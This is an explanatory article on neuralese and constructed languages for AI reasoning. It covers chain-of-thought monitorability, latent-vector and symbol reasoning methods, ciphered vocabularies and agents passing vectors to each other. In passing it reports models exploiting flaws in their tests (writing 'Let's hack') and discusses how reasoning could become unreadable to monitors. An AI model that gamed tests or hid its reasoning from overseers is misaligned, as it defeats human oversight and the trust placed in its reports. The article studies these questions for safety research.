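# Neuralese and Constructed Languages for AI Reasoning: Arguments for and against Them as a Route to Alignment

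## How language models reason in text and where their characters come from

Neuralese is reasoning that a language model passes from step to step in its own vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of in words. Before answering a hard question, most advanced language models write out intermediate steps, usually in English, that people or other programs can read. Many safety researchers want models to keep reasoning in words because the written steps sometimes reveal that a model is cheating or planning harm. The argument for the alternatives is that a model that reasoned in vectors, in invented symbols or in a constructed language (one that people or a training process designed on purpose) might be less likely to take over the characters and motives found in human writing, or might be easier to train well. Both positions depend on how a language model computes and how training changes it.

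### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list. K2-Horizon is a family of open models that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in 2026. All but the smallest use a list of 250,624 tokens, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). A language model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers.

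Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe what happens in a layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. First, in a step called attention, each position in the text takes in a weighted mix of information from only itself and the positions before it. Then a small network reworks the vector at each position separately. The model adds the result of each step to the vector that came in, so the layer revises its input. The vector at one position after a given layer is called the hidden state, and it holds what the model has computed there so far. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each hidden state consists of 6,144 numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives smaller figures for the larger of its two open models, which has 36 layers, 2,880 numbers per hidden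 state and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

After the top layer, the model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token on the list. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of a token = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. This step is called sampling. The software adds the new token to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is called a pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

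### Why long calculations need written steps

Within a forward pass, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but it cannot move back to an earlier layer. If a result first appears in layer 50 of 61, only the eleven layers above can use it, whether at that position or a later one. If the model writes the result as a token, the token enters at the first layer and all 61 layers can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long run of dependent steps has to pass through it.

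Suppose someone has three books of 400 pages each, reads 20 pages a day, and wants to know how many days the books will last. A model that answers at once has to get to "60" in a single pass through its layers, so some layers must work out 3 × 400 and later ones must divide the result by 20. A model with a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes for itself before it answers, might first write, "3 books of 400 pages make 1,200 pages. 1,200 divided by 20 is 60." The passes that produce "1,200" only have to do the multiplication. That number then becomes part of the input, which leaves a single division for the passes that produce "60". A problem with more steps would need a longer chain, but no single pass would get much harder.

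A pass can do a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence. Adding a thousand numbers takes many additions, but they can be done in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Squaring a number a thousand times, keeping only the remainder after division by some large number each time, has no such obvious shortcut, because each round needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this difference.

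Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T elementary logic gates can, provided its vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. Without those tokens, its depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence. They also trained small models on repeated squaring and similar tasks, and found that models that wrote out steps succeeded with few layers, while models that answered directly needed a huge number of layers or failed altogether. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), adds that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by using the written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model whose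 number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length cannot solve some problems, such as finding out whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. All these theorems concern what some setting of a model's parameters could compute as inputs grow without end, but it takes experiments to find out whether training ever finds that setting.

Models were reasoning in text before most of the theory about it was written. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, including a sum about tennis balls much like the one about books, and large models began to work through new problems in the same way. The paper's controls matter for any debate about the language of reasoning. A Google model called LaMDA did no better than when it answered directly if it wrote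 a row of dots in place of the steps, or if it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, a set of harder school word problems. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of turning such questions straight into equations. So for LaMDA, at least, the extra passes were not enough by themselves, and the meaning of the tokens also mattered.

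Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the effect of length directly. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open Chinese model from 2024, answered 800 GSM8K problems twice, once with room for only 32 tokens and once with room for 2,048 and an instruction to reason step by step. It got 39.9% right the first way and 93.8% the second. The gap widened with the number of arithmetic steps in the solution:

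| Steps in the solution | Problems | Right without written steps | Right with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The bottom row covers only 14 problems, so its 7.1% is a single correct answer. The fall between three steps and four is much better supported. Memorised answers do not explain it, since a large gap remained (30.4% against 90.1%) on a version of the test with changed names and numbers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that is mostly about knowledge, writing steps added only 2.4 percentage points. Kurtulush concedes that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of writing things down from the benefit of computing for longer, because a transformer can only compute for longer by producing more tokens. A smaller model of the same family got 23.1% without written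 steps, so bigger models seem to do more in a single pass, and the point at which a model has to start writing has probably moved since 2024.

### Why people can read the steps

A model could write "teapot" instead of "1,200" and reason just as well, if its later passes had learned to treat "teapot" as 1,200. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle give tokens completely different meanings that nobody can decode. Models mostly keep the ordinary meanings because of the order in which they are trained.

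Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Some of this text was synthetic. The team's programs generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the family's pretraining, but this is still largely human language at second hand. To predict such text well, a model has to use "1,200" the way people do.

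Post-training then makes the predictor useful. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict examples of good responses. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts receive scores and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a check of the answer or from a second model that has learned which responses people rank higher. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a model from the South Korean company Naver, describes the use of both kinds of score.

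Reinforcement learning affects a chain of thought differently from pretraining. In the sum about books, the reward depends on the answer, so any steps that reliably lead to "60" will earn it, whether or not they are in English. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with such rewards, without first showing it worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well but that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-style thinking, then applied reinforcement learning that also rewarded consistent language. Naver's developers likewise added terms to the reward to regulate format, repetition and language consistency.

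Korbak and colleagues say that pretraining leaves models with a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use words in their chains of thought roughly as people use them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute this to how the tokens are trained. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning push them towards imitating human text, while reasoning training pushes them towards being useful for solving problems. They think imitation has so far shaped the chain of thought more, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this. K2-Horizon, where pretraining still takes up most of the computing budget, is consistent with their account, though it is only one family of models. R1-Zero suggests that the tendency can weaken fairly early, and that developers who want readable reasoning may have to work to keep it.

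Readable reasoning steps help people supervise a model. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" through which developers could see where a calculation had gone wrong. Korbak and colleagues propose using it to look for bad intent as well. An automated monitor would read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that developers could block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Monitoring works best on tasks too long for the model to finish without writing, because some of its reasoning must then appear in the text. On shorter tasks it relies on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that there was no hidden reasoning.

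### Where the characters come from

Pretraining on human text teaches a model about people. Stories have characters and forum posts have authors, and what comes next often depends on what those people want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that next-word prediction leads models to infer the goals and beliefs of a text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what the models write. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can simulate. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor.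 The model begins with a range of characters that would fit the conversation and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. Post-training narrows the range much further, to the helpful character that users talk to, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On their account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves, and the model plays the Assistant by drawing on the people, fictional characters and fictional AIs in its training text.

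Human text therefore gives a model both the meanings that let an overseer follow "1,200" from one step to the next and the characters whose aims the model can take on. Whether a model can have one without the other has become a practical question. In September 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that lets it do more of its computing between written tokens. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Astra still writes out much of its reasoning. What would be gained and lost if a model's reasoning steps were not in a human language at all?

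## Kinds of reasoning language that people cannot read

A model could replace ordinary human language with vectors that never become text, symbols that get their meaning during training, English words whose meaning has shifted, English behind a cipher, or a language such as Lojban, which people designed around formal logic. Anyone can learn Lojban from a textbook, but nobody has a dictionary for a model's vectors. A cipher hides English text from the reader without changing its content. Many authors call several of these "neuralese". *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposal for clearer terms, reports that AI safety researchers misunderstand each other because some use the word for endless chains of vectors and others for an alien language written in tokens.

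### How "neuralese" came to mean several things

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used "neuralese" for messages between programs. In one example, two simulated cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. At every time step, each car's network takes in an observation, its own memory vector and a message vector from the other car. It outputs a new memory, a new message and a value for each possible action. The networks learned both driving and messaging from reward alone, so no human text went into the language. The messages might encode the cars' coordinates or only mark when they enter and leave the crossing, and an observer can't tell which by looking at the numbers.

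Later authors applied the word "neuralese" to the reasoning of a single model. AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI, uses it for passing a model's vectors back to its early layers. These vectors might carry over 1,000 times more information than words do, and AI 2027 calls them neuralese because people would probably find them hard to interpret. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes this passage. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* adds the condition that the chain of vectors must be able to go on indefinitely.

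*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* measures this by how many heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, a model can do in a row before the information has to pass through something people can understand. The measure is adapted from a definition by the researcher Fabien Roger. More than 10,000 operations would count as a break with current practice, though Roger's own threshold was 100,000. One pass through the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from China, takes about 470 of these operations.

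Other definitions are much broader. Marks and colleagues define neuralese as a private language in a model's reasoning traces that works well for the task but that human monitors cannot understand. This could include written tokens, although *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explicitly excludes drift towards alien dialects. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, traces the history of the word and reports that Microsoft recently defined it as AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. Read literally, this definition would include even plain English that agents sent through a channel nobody watched.

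Whether a given model uses neuralese can depend on the definition. *What is neuralese?*, a 2026 post for general readers, treats OpenAI's Astra as a possible hybrid because the model reportedly sends vectors around a loop between written steps. This counts as some neuralese under AI 2027's definition, but probably not under the 10,000-operation definition, if Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is right. An advantage of the narrower definitions, which cover only vectors, is that engineers can apply them by looking at how the model works, whereas whether a text is intelligible depends on who is reading it.

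### Five cases and three questions

The source of a language's meanings matters to the debate about alignment, because motives and characters from human text may have come with them. Overseers also need to know whether anyone could translate the reasoning back into ordinary language, even in principle, and who has the means to do so.

| What the model reasons in | Meaning learned from human text? | Translatable in principle? | Who holds the key? |
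|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors fed back into the model | Partly, if the model first learned from text | Probably, with some loss | Nobody; it is implicit in the model's parameters |
| New symbols that get their meaning in training | Indirectly at most | Often, by studying how the model uses them | Nobody, until someone works it out |
| Ordinary words that have drifted in meaning | Originally, but training or use has changed it | Usually, by comparing words with actions | Nobody has written it down |
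| Ordinary text under a systematic substitution | Yes | Yes, exactly | Whoever has the substitution table |
| A dead or designed human-style language | Yes | Yes, like other foreign languages | Anyone with a grammar and a dictionary |

### Vectors and new symbols

*Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025), a survey of latent reasoning, describes each step as a dense vector or a transformation of the model's hidden states. Human text strongly shapes these vectors in a model trained on most of the web. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that post-training mostly reuses the concepts a model formed in pretraining. For instance, if researchers build a tool that splits a pretrained model's hidden states into recognisable features, it usually still works after post-training. They caution that reused concepts may simply be the easiest for researchers to find.

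This evidence also comes mostly from models that reason in text. A model trained for a long time to feed vectors back into itself might move further from its starting point. People have written down a great deal of step-by-step reasoning for models to imitate, but *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that there is no equivalent collection of reasoning in vectors, so the model would have to learn to reason that way from its training task.

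Translation usually relies on people who speak both languages, but nobody speaks both English and the language of vectors. Andreas and colleagues instead paired each vector with the phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs. They also show why some loss is likely. If one language has a name for every shape and another only distinguishes shapes with few sides from shapes with many, "hexagon" has no exact equivalent in the second. English is richer than that and can use a whole paragraph where one word won't do, but a translator would still have to know which distinctions the vector encodes.

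New symbols are easier to study because researchers can count and compare them as separate units. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), groups of agents (models that act on their own over many steps) invented words for unfamiliar objects in a naming game. The detailed case study had five agents, five objects and 200 rounds. At first the agents coined many words and agreed on none. Then some words disappeared and a few became dominant. The researchers could link the invented words to English descriptions that matched how the objects looked.

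So an invented word can be perfectly translatable, but this was a favourable case because the researchers could look at the same objects as the agents. A symbol for the state of a half-finished proof has no visible object to compare it with, so a translator would have to work out its meaning from what the model does next.

### Words that change their meaning

*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* uses the term "language drift" for clipped and ungrammatical sentences, mixtures of human languages, jargon and invented language. It treats steganography separately, as text that looks readable but carries a hidden message, and recommends that people stop calling drift "steganography" or "neuralese".

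A mixture of human languages is a mild case. If a chain of thought switches between English and Chinese, as that of DeepSeek's R1-Zero may have done, someone who reads only English can still follow it with the help of a bilingual reader or a translation program, as long as each word keeps its dictionary meaning. The reasoning is harder to read if the model gives a new meaning to a word it learned from people, such as using "teapot" to stand for 1,200. No dictionary records that meaning, so an overseer has to infer it from the calculations in which the word appears.

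This kind of drift happens easily. Baronchelli recalls Facebook's 2017 negotiating bots, which began to diverge from human language when both learned from each other. The researchers then kept one bot fixed as a model trained on human dialogue, so the other still had to deal with ordinary human language.

Words can also take on new meanings between agents without any further training. Baronchelli describes experiments in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on the model Qwen gave the objects names such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time in the last 20 rounds. For agents from different groups the figure was 16%, even after the researchers matched the groups' objects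 in the way that produced the most agreement. An observer who knew English could not have worked out from the word alone which object was "red", and learning one group's usage would have helped little with another's.

In a simulated town, agents used "clean null" for a claim that had been properly tested and had shown no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. The English meaning is still a good guide, but a reader also has to know what the tool counted as a proper test. Human workplaces produce jargon in much the same way. Baronchelli's team followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages and found that most stayed local, while a few came into wider use.

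AI agents can develop a shared vocabulary without anyone planning it. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 usernames that agents made up on a wiki, with no instructions about what to call themselves. The agents built the names from pieces such as "Open", "Helper" and "Scout", using 4,128 pieces in total but only 256 different ones. The probability that a new name contained a given piece was close to the share of the last thirty names that contained it. This explains how a form spreads through a group, but it explains less about how a word acquires a meaning, because a username hardly needs one.

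Some philosophers would deny that the meanings had changed. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the conventions of a language give a word its ordinary meaning, whatever its user intends, and that this holds for chatbots too. On that view, "red" still means red, and the agents in the guessing game were misapplying it. This is a sensible starting assumption for a chain of thought in plain English. But a monitor has to predict what the next agent will do when it reads "red", and for that, the group's use of the word matters more than its ordinary meaning. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions, which amounts to working out from the record how the group uses each word.

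### Ciphers

Suppose a fixed table replaces every word with another, so that "the butler hid the knife" becomes "seven lamp green seven river". Anyone with the table can recover the original sentence exactly, but to everyone else the result is gibberish. A model that reasoned this way would be as hard to read as one that used invented symbols, though its reasoning would still be English in every respect except appearance.

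In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how well language models work in a permuted vocabulary, which would let customers send text to an AI company without revealing what it said. Across seven standard tests, four open models retrained on the altered text kept between 82% and 87% of their normal average score. Without retraining they kept less than 45%, and much of that was probably guesswork, since most of the tests are multiple-choice. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems where guessing rarely helps, the models got under 2% right without retraining and between 63% and 81% with it. Their normal scores ranged from 73% to 76%, and two of the models did better in the altered vocabulary than in English, perhaps because the retraining gave them practice at reasoning.

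The losses were larger on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where one model fell from 67% to 47%. But the retraining took only hours, far less than pretraining, so most of the surviving knowledge must have come from the original pretraining text. Kim and Kang did not study personas, but if a model can carry facts and arithmetic over into an altered vocabulary, there is no obvious reason why it would not carry over personas too.

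In Kim and Kang's system the customer holds the key, and simulated attackers without it recovered almost none of the text. This protects the customer but could also prevent an overseer from reading the text. Kim and Kang acknowledge that the method could hide malicious content from moderators, and that the retraining somewhat weakened the models' safety behaviour. A cipher has little value as a route to alignment, because it makes the reasoning unreadable without removing anything human from it. If the overseers have the key, the model is in effect reasoning in English again.

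### Dead and designed languages

Scholars can read Sumerian, which died out as a spoken language about four thousand years ago, partly because ancient scribes left word lists that paired it with Akkadian. Vectors lack this kind of bilingual evidence. Designed languages come with their own explanations. In the seventeenth century, John Wilkins divided the universe into forty categories and built words from them. *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, an essay on why such schemes disappoint, quotes Jorge Luis Borges's examples: "de" meant an element, "deb" fire and "deba" a flame. Most people could not read a chain of thought in any of these languages, but an overseer could hire an expert or run a translation program.

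Wang and Wen (2025), in *Building a Unified AI-Centric Language System*, propose a new language for AI that borrows from Esperanto, which has regular word endings, and Lojban, whose grammar aims to give each sentence only one possible structure. They object to ambiguous sentences like "I saw the man with the telescope", irregular forms that take up extra tokens, and biases such as pairing "doctor" with "he". Developers would translate all the training data into the new language and train a model only on that. Software would translate users' questions into the language and the model's answers back out of it. Wang and Wen expect such a model to need fewer parameters and less computation.

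Wang and Wen did not test any of this. They end by suggesting an experiment in which one network would learn a small artificial language and another of equal size would learn English, and researchers would compare their accuracy, speed, memory use and fairness. Translating training text into an artificial language would also leave its human characters in place, and Wang and Wen do not claim otherwise. A translated novel about a treacherous robot would still describe the robot's treachery, and a more regular grammar might make it easier to follow.

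*On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages* gives a reason to doubt the efficiency gains as well. It argues that general-purpose designed languages have not made people noticeably more rational, while mathematical notation has been enormously useful because it is specialised. Notation builds in what a field has already discovered and gives short forms to the operations that the field uses most. For example, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism began as twenty equations and ended up as four, with only about 23 characters in total. A language for every subject has no such body of knowledge to build in. This argument is based on human experience, and a network that learned a designed language from the start might behave differently. Wang and Wen's experiment could help to settle whether it would.

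Dense notation, such as that of advanced physics, belongs with the designed languages, even though nearly everyone finds it unreadable. People gave the symbols their meanings, models learned them from human papers and textbooks, and anyone can look them up in a university library. If a model starts adding its own symbols without defining them, a physicist would have to work out what they mean from how the model uses them.

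## How models reason in vectors and invented symbols

Wang and Wen's designed language is still a proposal, but researchers have built models that reason in vectors or in new symbols. Nearly all learned to do so from written reasoning, and most are small. Some perform as well as models that write out their steps, with much shorter reasoning, while others do much worse.

### Coconut

Much of this work goes back to Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method from Meta that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary language model scores the possible next tokens, samples one, looks up its embedding (the vector that stands for it), and feeds that into the first layer to begin the next pass. Coconut skips the scoring, sampling and lookup, and feeds the top hidden state directly into the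 first layer, which is possible because it has the same length as an embedding.

In the sum about the three books, a model that writes its steps has to turn its state into "1,200" before it can continue. With Coconut, the next pass starts from a vector that might hold 1,200 along with other results from the layers, such as that a division comes next. Special tokens mark where the vector reasoning begins and ends. A model can learn when to end it, but Hao and colleagues found that a fixed number of vectors worked about as well.

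The researchers started with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and trained it to solve problems with written steps. Then they replaced the first step with vectors (two per step for arithmetic), trained the model again, replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, training scored the model only on the remaining text. A vector therefore just needs to help the model predict that text, so it can encode something more useful than the step it replaced.

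The best-known claim about Coconut is that a vector can keep several options open at once, as in a breadth-first search, where a program explores all the branches one level at a time. Hao and colleagues based this claim on tests with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote. Each puzzle lists facts that place one made-up category inside another, and the model has to find a chain of facts leading from a character to the right category. When GPT-2 reasoned in words, it had to choose one branch at each step, and it often reached a dead end and then made up a fact to get out. In one puzzle, when the researchers made Coconut switch to words after a single vector, it spread its predictions over several branches, with the likeliest at 33%. When it switched after two vectors, it put 87% on a category from a different branch. Coconut got 97.0% of the puzzles right, against 77.5% with written steps.

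Control experiments showed that most of the gain on ProsQA came from the gradual training schedule, and that the vectors added little. When the researchers ran the same training with a meaningless "pause" token in place of each vector, the model got 96.6%. With nothing in place of the removed steps, it got 95.5%. The vectors added more on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the model got 34.1% with vectors, 24.1% with pause tokens and 21.6% with nothing. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) similarly argues from chess that a model's trained weights matter more than its vectors do as a scratchpad.

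### Copying written reasoning into vectors

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame Coconut's weaker results on its many stages, since a model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. CODI trains in one stage, with a single model doing two jobs. As the teacher, it reads a question and learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it reads the same question, produces six vectors and then answers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

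loss = α × (teacher's error on the steps and the answer) + β × (student's error on the answer) + γ × (distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden states just before the answer)

The third term compares the two hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:", in every layer, and moves the student's state closer to the teacher's. If six vectors leave the model in the same state as a written solution would, it should then give the same answer. Shen and colleagues also cut the last step from the written solutions because it contains the answer. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its hidden state would contain little information about the reasoning.

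CODI constrains where the student ends up but not the steps it takes to get there. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a helper network that ties each vector to one written step during training. Developers then remove the helper, so it adds no computation when the model is in use. *SIM-CoT* attributes the unstable training of earlier methods to too little guidance of this kind. On GPT-2, the method beat CODI by 4.3%, Coconut by 8.2% and even written reasoning by 2.1%. For this small model, at least, vectors worked better when training tied them more closely to human-style steps.

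### Looping layers and mixing vectors with words

Coconut gives a model more computation by adding positions to the sequence. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs some of its layers several times at the same position, without lengthening the sequence. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers read the input, four repeat, and two produce the output. With 32 rounds, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Each round takes in the previous round's result and the original input, which keeps the process stable. The number of rounds varied at random during training so that the finished model could run with few or many.

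This model learns from ordinary text, needs no examples of reasoning in vectors, and can still write out its steps. On GSM8K with written steps, it got 34.8% right with 32 rounds and 0% with one, though it had had little practice with a single round. A twin that Geiping and colleagues trained without loops gives a fairer comparison. After 180 billion tokens each, the looped model got 9.0% and the twin 1.8%. But the loops used far more computation per token, and they helped less on questions that mainly test recall.

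Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the word and add the vector. Their model samples a token as usual, then combines its embedding with the top hidden state that produced it:

next input = (A × hidden state) ⊙ σ(B × embedding)

A and B are tables of learned numbers, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The word thus scales the numbers in the vector. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a pass. People can still read a normal chain of thought, but it no longer contains everything that one step passes to the start of the next.

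A third design alternates between vectors and text. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reason partly in vectors while writing out their searches, code and some key steps. The model writes a marker to switch to vectors, and a small adapter network then adds a learned correction to each hidden state before it becomes the next input. The model returns to text when the corrected vector is closer to the embedding of the exit marker than to that of any other token. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% with the adapter and 71.4% with uncorrected hidden states, as in Coconut.

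Zou and colleagues made their training data from 54,000 written examples by marking some steps for silent reasoning. The adapter learned to produce vectors close to the embeddings of the words in those steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, proper format and the use of several tools. The reward did not favour vectors over words, but the 14-billion-parameter model moved more of its reasoning into vectors as training went on.

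### Sixty-four new symbols

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes abstract chain of thought, a method that still uses tokens but gives the model new ones. The IBM team added 64 symbols, with random embeddings and names such as TOKEN_F, to a model's vocabulary and let the model write up to 128 of them before each answer.

The symbols mean nothing at first, so the model has to learn a use for them. In the first phase, it is given a question, a written solution, a string of symbols (initially random) and the answer. A mask stops the answer from drawing on the written solution directly, but the answer can draw on the question and on the hidden states at the symbols, which can draw on the solution. Anything useful in the written steps therefore has to reach the answer through the symbols. The second phase removes the written solution and trains the model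 on symbols it produces from the question alone. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning refines the result, with a second model scoring the answers.

The warm-up was essential. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) scored 82.0% on MATH-500, about the same as before any training. Adding the warm-up raised its score to 90.8%. Ramji and colleagues also found that a few symbols became very common and most stayed rare, roughly as words do in human languages. Shuffling the symbols lowered the model's score by nearly eight percentage points, so some of the meaning depended on their order. Researchers still don't know what any individual symbol means.

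### How much a vector can carry

The usual argument for vectors is that putting them into words loses information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. AI 2027 bases its figure of over 1,000 times on calculations like this.

But 65,536 bits is the size of the container. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula, in which m vectors can carry

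m × d × log₂(B) bits

where d is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information, and B is the number of values of each that the system can tell apart. Suppose that only 200 of the 4,096 numbers count and that later layers can distinguish four levels of each. The vector then carries 200 × 2 = 400 bits, about as much as 24 tokens. Even this is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that every combination of values can occur and says nothing about whether the model has learned to use them. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that vectors may also hold noise and accidental correlations.

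Zou and colleagues replaced every vector in a silent stretch with the embedding of the nearest token, which keeps only that token's identity. On MATH-500, the larger model fell from 88.2% to 87.2% and the 8-billion-parameter one from 84.6% to 82.6%. When they put in vectors from a different problem instead, the scores dropped to 48.6% and 44.8%. So the models depended heavily on what the vectors contained, but nearly all of the useful content could have been put into words. This may be because training pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of words. A model trained without that pull might use more of the vector space.

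Results from abstract chain of thought support the same conclusion. A choice among 64 symbols carries 6 bits, so a full trace of 128 symbols carries at most 768 bits, as much as about 46 ordinary tokens. Models using these traces came within two percentage points of written reasoning on MATH-500. If so few bits can nearly match a long written solution, the limited bandwidth of language is probably not what holds these models back on such problems.

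The comparison with 16.6 bits also understates how much ordinary models retain. A model that writes "1,200" keeps its earlier hidden states in memory, and later passes can read them through attention. As Wang and colleagues explain, the model has to write out a result or recompute it only when lower layers need it. Feeding back a vector saves that work but adds no new information about the problem, because in Coconut each vector is computed by fixed arithmetic from the question and the vectors before it.

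### When agents send each other vectors

The bottleneck is more severe between two agents, because the receiver normally can't access the sender's hidden states at all. Several systems therefore let agents pass vectors to each other. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested in July whether the receiver uses the information in these vectors. They compared the receiver's accuracy when it got no message, when it got the sender's message about the problem at hand, and when it got the sender's message about a different problem of the same kind.

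With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, vectors raised accuracy by 15.0 percentage points over no message. Vectors about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, so less than half of the gain depended on having the right problem. For Qwen3-8B, an even larger share of the gain was unrelated to the problem. On GSM8K, messages made almost no difference to the smaller model's accuracy because two effects nearly canceled out. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the right content raised it again by 5.2. Both effects changed sign in the larger model, although those estimates are rough because they come from only 60 problems.

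An extra message can help by giving the receiver more to compute with, regardless of its content. Zhang and Emu's main comparisons don't include a message in words, so they don't show whether text would have done better. *LatentLens* (2026) offers a possible reason why content has only a weak effect. Small classifiers trained to recognise a message's subject did almost as well on vectors as on text at the first step, but they fell further behind as the sender added more vectors, and their ability to make finer distinctions between subjects declined fastest.

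### Scores against written reasoning

The table compares models that use vectors or symbols with similar models that reason only in words. GAIA tests models on research-assistant tasks, such as finding and combining facts from the web, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from more than one article.

| Method | Tested by | Model | Test | With vectors or symbols | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
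| Coconut | Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 61.2% | 83.8% |
| CODI | Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI | Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Abstract chain of thought | Ramji and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| Abstract chain of thought | Ramji and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA (F1 score) | 58.8 | 58.1 |
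| Full-bandwidth transformer | Wang and colleagues | New model, 1 billion | GSM8K | 71.0% | 68.4% |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Wang and colleagues | New model, 1 billion | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 46.4% |
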